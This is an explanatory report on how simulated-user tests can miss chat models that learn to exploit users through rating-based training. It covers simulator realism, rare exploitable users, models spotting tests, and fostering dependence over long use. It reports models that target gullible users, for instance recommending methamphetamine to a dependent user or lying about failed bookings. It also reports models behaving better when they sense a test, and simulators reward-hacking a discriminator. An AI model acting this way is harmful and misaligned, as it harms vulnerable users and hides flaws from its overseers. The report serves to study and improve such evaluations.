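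The simulators were more cooperative than people. They gave all the relevant information at the start and tended to politely try another approach where people complained. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators' ratings were also unreliable. GPT-5.1, which Zhou and colleagues examined closely, rated the agent higher than people did on how human it seemed and on willingness to use it again, but was slightly stricter about whether it had completed the task. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between people and 24 simulators in coding and writing. The researchers narrowed it a little by combining pairs of simulators that reproduced different parts of human behaviour.

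In customer service, the four simulators fine-tuned on real conversations that Zhou and colleagues tried scored below most general-purpose models. Their scores on the index ranged from 46.9 to 67.2, apparently because they were bad at following complicated role-playing instructions. Suh and colleagues expected their own fine-tuned simulator to struggle with τ-bench for a similar reason. This is a problem for incentive tests, which usually need a user who sounds real and also sticks to an assigned part, such as a gambler who wants encouragement. Rewriting the prompt is not an easy fix either. When Zhou and colleagues told a role-playing model about the differences they had found, some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

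### Which way do the errors push the result?

An unrealistic simulator can make a test too easy to pass or too easy to fail, and the experimenter needs to know which. A test is too easy to pass if the simulated users' opinions and habits never change. The model then gains nothing by influencing them, just as in a one-turn test with a new user each time, so any learner would pass, including one that would manipulate real users as soon as doing so was rewarded.

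At the other extreme, an experimenter can tell the simulator to reward bad advice. Reasonably effective training will then produce a model that gives bad advice, and failing the test mostly confirms that the model can learn what the simulator was told to reward. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their action-advice environment is unrealistic in this way, because its simulated users have a good experience when they try something harmful.

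Their defence is that the simulated feedback matters even if only a small share of real users give feedback like it. They offer several reasons to expect that some do. Some people reward agreement, and some give their rating before the harm has appeared. Users often can't see what an assistant did with its tools, and a few may reward harmful replies on purpose.

A failed test is relevant if at least some real users resemble the simulated ones. For a pass to be equally strong evidence, the developer would need simulated counterparts for every kind of real user the model could exploit, and nobody has a list of those.

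Simulated users who are too cooperative can bias the result in either direction. In the booking environment, a simulated customer who doesn't mind hearing that the booking failed gives the assistant no reason to lie, so it passes. If the customer minds a lot but believes everything the assistant claims, lying earns more reward than it would with a more suspicious person, and the assistant may fail the test in a way that might not occur in deployment. The lack of complaints in simulated conversations suggests that the first error is common, but a developer can check directly by asking people and simulators to rate the same honest and dishonest replies.

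Generally inflated ratings may do less damage. Williams and colleagues only rank conversations against one another, so adding a point to every rating would not change the ranking. But if most conversations are tied near the top of the scale, the ratings give the training little basis for distinguishing a flattering reply from an honest one.

### Do simulated users change their minds as people do?

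Before testing whether a model influences simulated users, experimenters need to check that those users can change their minds, and by roughly the right amount. Krueger and colleagues settled this in their toy news site by writing a formula for how fast users' interests change. When a language model plays the user, experimenters have to measure that rate.

The experimenter could take a persuasion experiment that recorded people's opinions before and after a conversation, give simulated users the same starting opinions, and show them the same messages. Some simulated users should see a neutral conversation instead, because their answers may wander without any persuasion. The comparison is then

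relative influence = (simulated shift after persuasion − simulated shift after neutral talk) / (the same difference for people)

Suppose persuasion adds 8 points on a 100-point scale for real users and 2 for simulated ones. The test would then reward changing minds only a quarter as much as real use does, so a pass would be weak evidence. If the test instead rewarded it three times as much as real use does, the experimenter should be more suspicious of a fail.

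Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran much of this comparison, without the neutral conversations, in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including a universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six language models then simulated each person. When the models were given the person's real starting view, five of the six showed no significant average bias in the final view. When they had to generate the starting view from the person's demographics and personality, they failed to predict people's final views.

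Even with the right starting views, the models' opinions changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. An experimenter who checks only averages could miss this difference. The average movement is 0.4 steps whether one person in five moves two steps on a five-point scale or two simulated users in five move one step. But if only a two-step change makes someone rate a reply differently, influence would be rewarded by the people and never by the simulated users. The models also produced too many neutral opinions, so a simulated population may lack the committed partisans who would most reward agreement with extreme views.

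The models may also respond to different arguments than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) took replies from an online forum where people state whether a reply changed their view, and asked language models to judge the same replies. Agreement was slight, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.079 to 0.178, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The models gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. A model trained on such users might never learn that guilt or fear works on people, and might learn to mention credentials that impress people less.

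*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to a chatbot with a hidden motive than forum arguments are. In the study, 1,035 people sought everyday advice from GPT-4o, which in some conditions secretly steered them, for example towards dependence on it or risky investments. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of 5 to 10 exchanges. Language models' predictions of the shifts in belief correlated with the actual shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5, which corresponds to explaining roughly 9 to 25% of the variation. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little.

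These predictions came from models reading about a user, so they don't directly measure how a simulated user would react. The data would still be a good standard for the preliminary check, since the conversations include the kind of steering that worries developers. Shen and colleagues also found that automated measures of manipulative tactics did not track how much people's beliefs changed, so a judge that counts such tactics in a chat test may be a poor measure of influence.

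### When the user becomes someone else

A simulated user can also appear to change because the language model has started playing a different person. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, so the simulator may play the man as a serious athlete. The other speaks more generally, and the simulator may play him as less active, even though the prompt is the same. One version of the man may then be happier with his coach because he is easier to please, not because the coach is better.

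With real people, random assignment keeps such background traits the same on average in both groups. A simulator fills in the traits as it goes along, using the assistant's replies as clues. To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about something that the conversation could not have changed, and compare the answers:

distance = ½ Σ |P(answer | coach 1) − P(answer | coach 2)|

If 60% of the users who met the first coach say they played sport at school, and 40% of those who met the second coach say so, the distance between the two groups' answers is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. A coach can't change whether someone played sport at school, so if the distance is larger than chance would produce, the simulator must have changed the person it was simulating. Small samples produce some distance by chance, and an experimenter can estimate how much by comparing two batches of users who met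 the same coach.

During an incentive test, the assistant changes after every training round, so the simulated population could keep drifting. Ratings might rise because encouraging replies lead the simulator to play a more gullible user. This would look like auto-induced distributional shift but would come from the simulator. The drift can also help a model pass, because after a frank reply the simulator may start playing someone who values frankness and give the reply a high rating that the original user would not have given.

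Lin and colleagues recommend writing more of the relevant traits into the prompt, so the simulator has fewer to fill in. They found that this can reduce the bias substantially, but adding irrelevant traits helps inconsistently and sometimes makes it worse.

### Simulators trained to pass for people

Some researchers now train simulators to be hard to tell from real users. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) rewarded a simulator for pursuing its assigned goal and for fooling a discriminator, a small model that learns to separate real users' messages from simulated ones. When they kept the discriminator fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages over fewer turns, which is a case of reward hacking. They therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps.

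Their simulator stayed on task and sounded natural in 46.2% of conversations. The best earlier simulator, the fine-tuned one from Suh and colleagues, met this stricter standard in only 14.1%, although it had produced the better assistant in the study with 283 people.

*DIAL* (2025) describes a similar contest between a simulator and a discriminator, which aims to make the discriminator do no better than chance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, used a language model as the judge and later asked 360 people to pick the real user's message from a pair. In chat, they picked the simulator's message 57% of the time. A perfect copy would be picked 50% of the time, so the simulator may have learned what people expect a user to sound like. The researchers had already capped the reward for seeming human because the simulator had exploited the judge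 in early runs.

Gul and colleagues gave their discriminator only the user's messages, because the assistants' different styles would otherwise reveal which users were simulated. The discriminator therefore can't check whether a message is a plausible reaction to what the assistant has just said. A simulator could score well for sounding like a person but be unmoved by flattery that would work on most people.

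Training data also limits simulators. They learn from conversations with existing assistants, and if few of those assistants were manipulative, the simulator must extrapolate how people respond to manipulation. Suh and colleagues warn that an assistant may steer conversations away from anything in the simulator's training data and then exploit its mistakes. A model learning to manipulate its users would do much the same, so the simulator may be least reliable in the cases the test is meant to detect.

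### What if the model can tell that it is in a test?

Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported that advanced models can often tell tests from real use, at rates well above chance, and sometimes say so in their written reasoning. In some of these evaluations, models behaved better when they treated the situation as a test. Simulated users could easily give a test away. When GPT-5.6-Sol played the user for Gul and colleagues, only 10.2% of its conversations passed as real with at least one of three detectors, two of which used a model with 395 million parameters. A far larger chat model could probably pick up the same signs, but the experiment didn't test whether any assistant does.

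If a model can recognise simulated users, passing the test is weaker evidence for two reasons. A model that is more careful when it suspects a test will produce fewer exploits, so training has fewer of them to reinforce. The model may also learn to behave well only with users who sound simulated. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training can tie a habit to whatever cues are present, such as unusually polite users with complete, tidy requests. Longer training partly addresses the first problem, because any exploit that does appear is still rewarded, but it does not address the second.

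The experimenter can look for this by testing the trained model with gradually more realistic users. Suh and colleagues suggest branching simulated conversations from real ones and continuing for only a few turns, which gives the simulator fewer chances to go wrong. If the model behaves worse as the users become more realistic, the original pass deserves little weight.

The last step is to let volunteers talk to the finished model, with a full debriefing afterwards like the one Shen and colleagues gave. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar compromise for ordinary evaluations, with simulators for the broad comparison and people for a smaller, varied set of tasks. Volunteers are also an imperfect standard. The people in the τ-bench study were acting out somebody else's booking, and they might have been less forgiving if the trip had been their own.

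## What if only a small share of real users can be exploited?

Most people who tell a chatbot about a gambling habit probably don't want encouragement and would rate it badly. Williams and colleagues therefore considered therapy-talk the setting where it was least realistic to make every user exploitable. They repeated the experiment with mixed populations, in which some users rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded sound advice.

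Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while behaving appropriately with the vast majority of other users. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share fell. The researchers gave one model trained with 2% gameable users two descriptions of the same person that differed only in character traits, and its advice changed with those traits.

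### How the model tells users apart

A model earns the most reward by targeting gameable users, because no other strategy pleases everybody. Suppose gameable users give a reward of 1 for encouragement and 0 for honest advice, and other users do the reverse. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that is honest with everyone averages 0.98, and one that encourages everyone averages 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart can average 1 by encouraging only the gameable users. Once a model is honest with the majority, it can gain more reward only by gaming the minority.

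In the 2% experiment, each conversation opened with notes on the user, including character traits, that gave the model strong cues about which users were gameable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these notes under instructions to make the gameable users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others independent. Williams and colleagues worried that this hint was too obvious, so they tried four other cues, with half of the users gameable.

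| What set the gameable users apart | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| No notes, but a fairly revealing first message | Gaming, faster than with the notes |
| No notes, and a first message that gave little away | Struggled to tell users apart in one turn, but had no trouble with two |
| Nothing at first, only how they replied later | Harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others |
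| Notes that mentioned red things, where other users' notes mentioned blue | Gaming, faster than with the "gullible" notes |

The colours show that a cue doesn't need to be related to vulnerability, as long as it correlates with how the user rates. A deployed model with long conversations and saved memories has many more possible cues than a short invented profile provides. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model's input usually contains nothing about who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

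When a cue is imperfect, the model will sometimes game the wrong person and get a bad rating. Gaming whoever shows the cue raises the average reward only if

(gameable share / other share) × (how many times more common the cue is among gameable users) × (gain from gaming a gameable user / loss from gaming another) > 1

If the gain and the loss are equal and half of the users are gameable, any cue that is more common among gameable users is enough to make targeting worthwhile on average. With 2% gameable, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them, and with 0.1%, more than 999 times. Williams and colleagues also expected the 75% and 20% in their third variant to change with the gameable share. Their experiments with half the users gameable are therefore weak evidence about which cues would be good enough to find a rare group.

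The loss from gaming the wrong user depends on the exploit, though. Encouraging theft would appal most people, but a little extra flattery might barely bother them. If the loss is only a tenth of the gain from gaming the right user, the cue needs to be about 5 times as common among exploitable users as among others when exploitable users make up 2% of the total, and about 100 times as common when they make up 0.1%. So being rare protects a group better against blatant exploits than against mild ones.

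### Why the benchmarks missed it

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on three public benchmarks. The first measures whether accuracy on 1,070 quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether feedback on 210 arguments, poems and maths solutions becomes warmer when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The third measures the toxicity of the model's completions of 400 unfinished sentences, each completed 25 times. The model trained with 2% of therapy-talk users gameable scored no differently from the original model.

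None of these benchmarks includes a gullible gambler, so they don't trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model to appear only in response to a particular cue, though here it came from ordinary training. Direct questions didn't reveal it either. A model trained with 10% gameable users said that recommending substance use was never excusable, but it recommended methamphetamine to a restaurant owner whose notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot.

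A model trained on action-advice also learned to lie about bookings in booking-assistance, so some of the gaming carried over to another environment, yet the benchmarks were not sensitive to it. Adding standard safety data to the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce harm in therapy-talk, even when this data made up as much as three quarters of the total.

Averages can hide the problem even when a test includes the right users and a perfect judge. If a share p of users is gameable, the overall rate of harm is

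(1 − p) × (rate among other users) + p × (rate among gameable users)

Suppose the model harms every gameable user and 1% of the others. If 2% of users are gameable, the overall rate of harm is about 3%. If 0.1% are gameable, the overall rate is about 1.1%. An evaluation of 1,000 conversations has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so nobody could distinguish that rate from the 1% of a model that doesn't target anyone. The developer could honestly report that the model passed on average, even though it harmed every gameable user.

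Reporting results separately for each type of user avoids this, as long as the tester knows which types to separate. An outside evaluator may not know, because the cue could be as arbitrary as a favourite colour. Williams and colleagues point out that only the company that trained a model can check its replies on the kind of conversations it was trained on.

### How many simulated users would it take?

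If a type of user makes up a share p of the population, a random sample of n users includes none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), so even a very rare type of user there would include many people.

| Share of users | None in 1,000 draws | None in 3,000 draws | None in 30,000 draws | People among 1.2 billion |
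|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | effectively zero | effectively zero | effectively zero | 24 million |
| 0.1% | 37% | 5% | effectively zero | 1.2 million |
| 0.01% | 90% | 74% | 5% | 120,000 |

A test with 1,000 simulated users therefore has more than a one in three chance of leaving out a type of user that includes 1.2 million real people. Even if the test includes one such user, one is hardly enough for a model to learn from. The experimenter needs about 15,700 draws for a 95% chance of including at least ten, and about 117,000 for the same chance of including at least a hundred. The larger number is close to the number of openings that Williams and colleagues generated for all four of their environments.

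There may also be many rare types. If twenty separate types each make up 0.1% of users, 3,000 draws have only about a 36% chance of including every type.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the experimenter draws simulated users at random from the real population. In practice, a language model writes them. Williams and colleagues asked Claude for 20 users at a time, showed it 20 earlier ones, and specified each user's problem and whether to make them gullible. Suppose a type of user makes up 0.1% of the real population, but the model writes it only a tenth as often. That type will then be missing from a set of 3,000 profiles 74% of the time. If the model never writes that type, adding more profiles doesn't help.

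The experimenter can test the model much more effectively on types of user they already know about by including far more of them than a random sample would. The 2% experiment did this in effect, since the researchers chose how many gameable users to include.

### How many real users are vulnerable?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three groups of people who might be easier to exploit.

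| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, and on that basis The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put the first group at about 560,000 people and each of the others at 1.2 million. If the shares stayed the same, those numbers would rise to 840,000 and 1.8 million with 1.2 billion users. The groups overlap, so we can't add them up.

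OpenAI warns that these are initial estimates and that small differences in measurement can change them a lot. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier correctly classifies 99% of them and 99% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.07% of all users, about fifteen times the true share, and only 6.5% of those flagged would actually show these signs. The true figures could therefore be quite far from the published ones.

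The difference between users and messages matters for testing. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, a random sample of 3,000 messages from real traffic has a 74% chance of containing none of them. OpenAI therefore also uses deliberately difficult test sets. On one with more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations, its automated grading found that an earlier version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 27% of the time and an updated version 92%. These rates don't represent ordinary traffic, where even a change from complete failure to complete success on messages showing signs of psychosis or mania would move the overall average by only 0.01 percentage points.

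Vulnerable users aren't necessarily the ones whose ratings can be gamed. Someone in a mental-health crisis may hate flattery that a healthy person might love. To find out whether there is an incentive to exploit people, we need to know how they rate the replies that could harm them.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. The study, led by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on the company's own chat service. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over decisions that should reflect their values. Severe cases of distorted belief, in which the model confirmed delusions or gave users fabricated information, made up 0.076% of conversations. About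 one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. At 100 million conversations a day, those rates would mean around 76,000 severe cases of distorted belief and 300,000 conversations with signs of severe vulnerability each day.

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of traffic. The average over all conversations therefore depends partly on how many of them are about software.

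The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher proportion of thumbs up than the baseline. So did conversations in which the user appeared to have actually adopted a false belief. The proportion fell below the baseline when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values or judgment, and in those conversations people often expressed regret. Users may therefore rate a harmful conversation poorly only if they notice the harm, so the model may be rewarded for harm they miss.

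This pattern doesn't prove that the harmful replies caused the better ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who trust the assistant completely might both ask it to confirm their suspicions and give it a thumbs up for almost anything. But the pattern is what we would expect if some real users could be exploited, and it held across all the subject areas.

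Sharma and colleagues also tested preference models, which learn to predict which replies people prefer and then supply the reward in training. Even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the disempowering reply on a set of 360 invented prompts chosen to elicit such replies.

### Whose ratings count?

Training on user feedback draws only on the users who give it, and they may be a tiny minority. At Meta, for instance, users gave the Love reaction to about 0.1% of replies. In a simulated test, every user typically rates every reply, so a type of user that makes up 0.1% of the population also supplies 0.1% of the ratings. In a real product, that type's share of the ratings could be much larger or smaller.

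If a type makes up a share p of users and each of them leaves k times as many ratings as other people do, its share of all ratings is

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If a type makes up 0.1% of users, k = 10 gives it about 1% of ratings. If those users also have five times as many conversations, k rises to 50 and their share of ratings to nearly 5%, more than twice the gameable share in the 2% experiment. These values of k are only illustrations, but heavy use is plausible among people who depend on a chatbot. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, some of the most dependent users exchanged hundreds of messages with the chatbot in a single conversation.

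Sharma and colleagues say that rated conversations differed from ordinary ones and may over-represent problematic interactions. Between late 2024 and late 2025, signs of disempowerment and vulnerability became more common in the rated conversations. The researchers couldn't tell whether vulnerable people had become more likely to leave ratings, users had become more open about their problems, or the models had changed. They suggest that as models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about them, which would make emotionally charged conversations a larger share of those rated.

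The bias could also run the other way for some groups. A person in crisis may never rate a response, in which case training wouldn't directly reward the model for exploiting them, though habits it learned with other users might still harm them. People who later regret following the model's advice may not return to give it a thumbs down, so training would lack the ratings that could have corrected the model.

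A developer can at least measure the first part of this by comparing users who leave ratings with those who don't, and can then build the simulated population to match the raters. The developer then has to measure the harm on all users, including those who never rate anything.

### Is the signal too weak to learn from?

One might reply that very rare users don't matter to training, because if a type of user supplies one rating in a thousand, the other 999 should outweigh it.

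The argument that rarity protects exploitable users is most convincing when the model can't tell them apart from everyone else. It then has to treat all users alike, and the majority's ratings determine how. If a clear cue identifies the exploitable users, most of the other users' ratings are for conversations without that cue, so they do less to stop the model from learning a special response to it. They still have some influence, because training on one kind of conversation can change the model's behaviour in others.

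Training only on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, can also strengthen a rare signal. With 2% gameable users, 160 conversations would include about three of them. If all three were among the ten best-rated, gameable users would supply 30% of the positive examples. The worst-rated conversations can also strengthen the signal, even before the model has tried any manipulation. A gameable user may rate frank advice very low, and training will then make frank advice less likely for users with the same cue.

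If only 0.1% of users were gameable, about one batch of 160 in every six or seven would include one. Even if selection favoured these users as strongly as possible, they would supply on average no more than 1.6% of the positive examples. The success of targeting at 2% therefore doesn't show that it would succeed at 0.1%. A product that trains on every rating, rather than only the extremes, might also strengthen the signal less.

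But a deployed product can collect far more data than a test. If one type of user supplies 0.1% of ratings, a test with 3,000 ratings would include about three from that type, while a product with ten million would include 10,000. More data doesn't strengthen the average push towards gaming, because those users still supply the same share of ratings, but it does make the push more consistent. The push can then add up over many updates, while in a small test it would be hidden by noise.

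Rarity therefore weakens the signal much more in the test than in deployment and makes a false negative more likely. In the loophole experiments with maths problems, tricks took hold only when the expected number of rewards was about two or more per step of 256 replies. If only 0.1% of users could reward an exploit, the expected number would be at most 0.26 per step, even if the model tried the exploit on all of them. That threshold may not apply to chat, but a model that passes a small test under such conditions has barely been tested on the rare type of user.

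### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Some extrapolation is unavoidable, since no test can include a billion users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting how a model will behave over many more queries than anyone has tested. The method starts from the fact that a model may answer a query safely once but give a harmful reply if it answers the same query many times. The share of harmful replies to a query is its elicitation probability.

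The experimenter measures this probability for each query in a small sample. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n reaches, so that Q(1,000) is roughly the highest probability to expect among 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that, for large n, the score of Q(n) rises linearly with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to larger n.

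This means that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in n. Suppose one user message in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of drawing a manipulative reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The negative natural logarithms of these chances are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase in n gives the forecast.

| One message in | Chance of a manipulative reply is at least |
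|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 13% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 26% |

In a population of a million, a model that almost always behaved well in the small sample would therefore manipulate some users about a quarter of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mostly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also forecast fairly accurately how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions.

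In their largest test, the method extrapolated across three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 simulated users to 1.2 billion real ones would take six. The method also assumes that the small sample comes from the same population as the large one, and invented personas don't come from the population of real users. A developer can come closer to meeting this assumption by taking opening messages from past conversations or a small public trial, although people may start using a new model differently.

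Targeted gaming is a more basic problem for the forecast. The straight line works if the worst messages are more extreme versions of fairly bad ones, so that the risk rises gradually towards the tail. But a model that has learned to target a rare group may behave almost perfectly with everyone else and badly whenever a cue identifies a member of that group. If nobody in the sample shows that cue, the ten highest scores will come from ordinary users, and the forecast may be too low however carefully the experimenter fits the line.

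The forecast also describes a finished model. If the training run in a small test included no gameable users, the model had no chance to learn to exploit them, and forecasting its behaviour over a billion conversations won't show what it would have learned from a billion people's ratings. To investigate that, the experimenter has to repeat the training with the gameable share set to, say, 10%, 2%, 0.5% and 0.1%, using enough conversations at each level for the model to encounter a similar number of gameable users. If targeting disappears at a lower share, the experimenter can check whether more training or a clearer cue brings it back. The results would give a developer some basis for judging whether a group is too small for a model to learn to exploit.

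## Can a short test speak for long relationships and repeated retraining?

An experimenter who worries about a rare type of user can add more of those users to the test, but making the test cover a longer period is harder. Some ways of exploiting people work only after weeks of use, and a test that ends sooner doesn't reward a model for learning them.

A chat model has three horizons whose lengths can vary independently: the turns within a conversation, the sessions one person has with the model, and the training rounds in which a new model learns from people who have been using the old one. The table compares these horizons in Williams and colleagues' test with those in a large chat service.

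| Horizon | In the test | In a deployed service |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in a conversation | One or two in the main runs | Sometimes hundreds |
| Sessions with the same person | One | Possibly daily for years, often with saved memories |
| Training rounds | Several, each with new users | New models that learn from users of the old ones |

The test's repeated training rounds give the model more practice, but they don't make the test's last horizon long, because every round brings users who have never talked to the model. The middle horizon doesn't depend on the product's memory feature, because people remember their earlier conversations even if the chatbot stores nothing. Someone who has taken every decision to a chatbot for a month may want something different from it by the end.

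### When would fostering dependence pay?

Suppose a model can treat a returning user in one of two ways. Honest help, which includes telling people when they could manage alone, earns a rating of 0.6 in every session. The alternative is to encourage the user to bring it every decision. People find this irritating at first, so it earns 0.4 for three sessions, but then they come to rely on the model and the rating rises to 0.7. After n sessions, where n is at least 3, the totals are

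honest help: 0.6n

fostering dependence: 3 × 0.4 + 0.7(n − 3) = 0.7n − 0.9

| Sessions | Honest help | Fostering dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 30.0 | 34.1 |

Honest help and fostering dependence do equally well over nine sessions, and fostering dependence does better from the tenth. In a test with eight sessions per user, a perfect optimiser would therefore choose honest help and pass. A larger model or more training wouldn't change the result, because the deployed service's incentive to foster dependence is absent from a test that short.

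The break-even point is very sensitive to reliant users' ratings. If those ratings were 0.61 instead of 0.7, it would rise from 9 sessions to 63, or about two months of daily use.

It also matters how much credit the training gives to later sessions. If each update considers only one session, 0.4 loses to 0.6 and the model has no reason to start fostering dependence. If each session counts γ times as much as the one before, and there is no limit on their number, dependence pays when the early losses are smaller than the later gains:

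0.2(1 + γ + γ²) < 0.1(γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ + …)

This simplifies to γ³ > 2/3, so γ must exceed about 0.87. The same calculation applies if training counts every session equally but users may leave, with γ as the chance that a user comes back each time. If that chance is 80% under either strategy, honest help scores higher, with an expected total of 3.0 per user. But dependence might itself bring users back, and if it raises that chance to 85%, the expected total under dependence is about 3.9. A score that adds up over visits can therefore reward dependence even if the ratings alone would not.

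### Why a longer horizon isn't always worse

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out how the horizon affects the incentive to influence people. The usual theory of reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. They use a family of them, written R_θ, where θ stands for everything in a person's state of mind that affects how they judge the system, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and the changed person then judges what it does next. If the system adds up people's reactions as they arrive, over a horizon of H steps, it maximises

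R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + … + R_θ(H−1)(step H − 1)

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward and argue that recommender systems trained on clicks roughly optimise it. Their example is Bob, who at first hates conspiracy content but would love it if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing it to him scores −100 at the first step and +100 at every later one. If leaving him alone scores 0, the running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so converting Bob beats leaving him alone from the third step.

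They then separate three effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, because a model can't learn a ten-step manipulation from training that stops after five steps. It also leaves more time for the gains from influence to make up for an initial loss of reward, as they do with Bob. But a longer horizon can also include later harms that a short one leaves out. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust the recommendations less afterwards, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not.

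They prove a theorem about the second effect. It applies when a person can be in only two states and the system can move them permanently from the original state to the new one. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, influence is optimal for any sufficiently long horizon. The dependence example meets this condition, since 0.7 exceeds 0.6. The theorem doesn't give one length that is enough in every case, so no fixed test length is safe in general. It also doesn't cover people who recover, and if dependence wears off, the incentive may never appear.

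These distinctions explain why earlier work on recommenders gave conflicting advice. Krueger and colleagues favoured short horizons to avoid incentives for influence. Farquhar, Everitt and their colleagues gave examples in which a single step was enough to create such an incentive. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each can be right about particular kinds of influence, and that no choice of horizon removes every incentive.

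A short test can therefore be too harsh as well as too lenient. Suppose flattery earns 0.8 per session for two sessions and then 0.5, because people stop believing the praise. Its total after n sessions is 0.5n + 0.6, which is more than honest help earns until the sixth session and less from the seventh. A model trained on three sessions per user would learn to flatter and fail the test, while the same training over twenty sessions would favour honesty.

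The longer horizon helps only if the harm from bad advice eventually lowers the score. If users lose money by following it but blame themselves, they keep giving high ratings, and training doesn't discourage the advice.

### Do people's ratings change over weeks?

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured this with 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, by adding a pattern to its internal activity at different strengths. The versions ranged from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking", meaning that the model joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user.

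In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the others. Helpfulness ratings barely differed at any point. Kirk and colleagues concluded that the short-term preferences used to train chat models overestimate how much people will approve of this behaviour later.

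This looks like the flattery example on a longer timescale. The lead shrank by about 0.36 points per session. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would disappear around session 32, and the accumulated lead would last until around session 62. So even a learner that added up engagement ratings over twenty sessions would have favoured the relationship-seeking style. The steady rate of decline is only a guess, since nobody measured past the twentieth session.

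Over the same month, however, people became sadder each week about their conversations ending. Their sadness grew faster with relationship-seeking models, although most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. At the end of the month, people who had talked to relationship-seeking models scored about 6 points out of 100 higher on interest in having an AI companion in future than those who had talked to relationship-avoiding ones. A single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind a month later. In 23% of participants, attachment rose while enjoyment fell.

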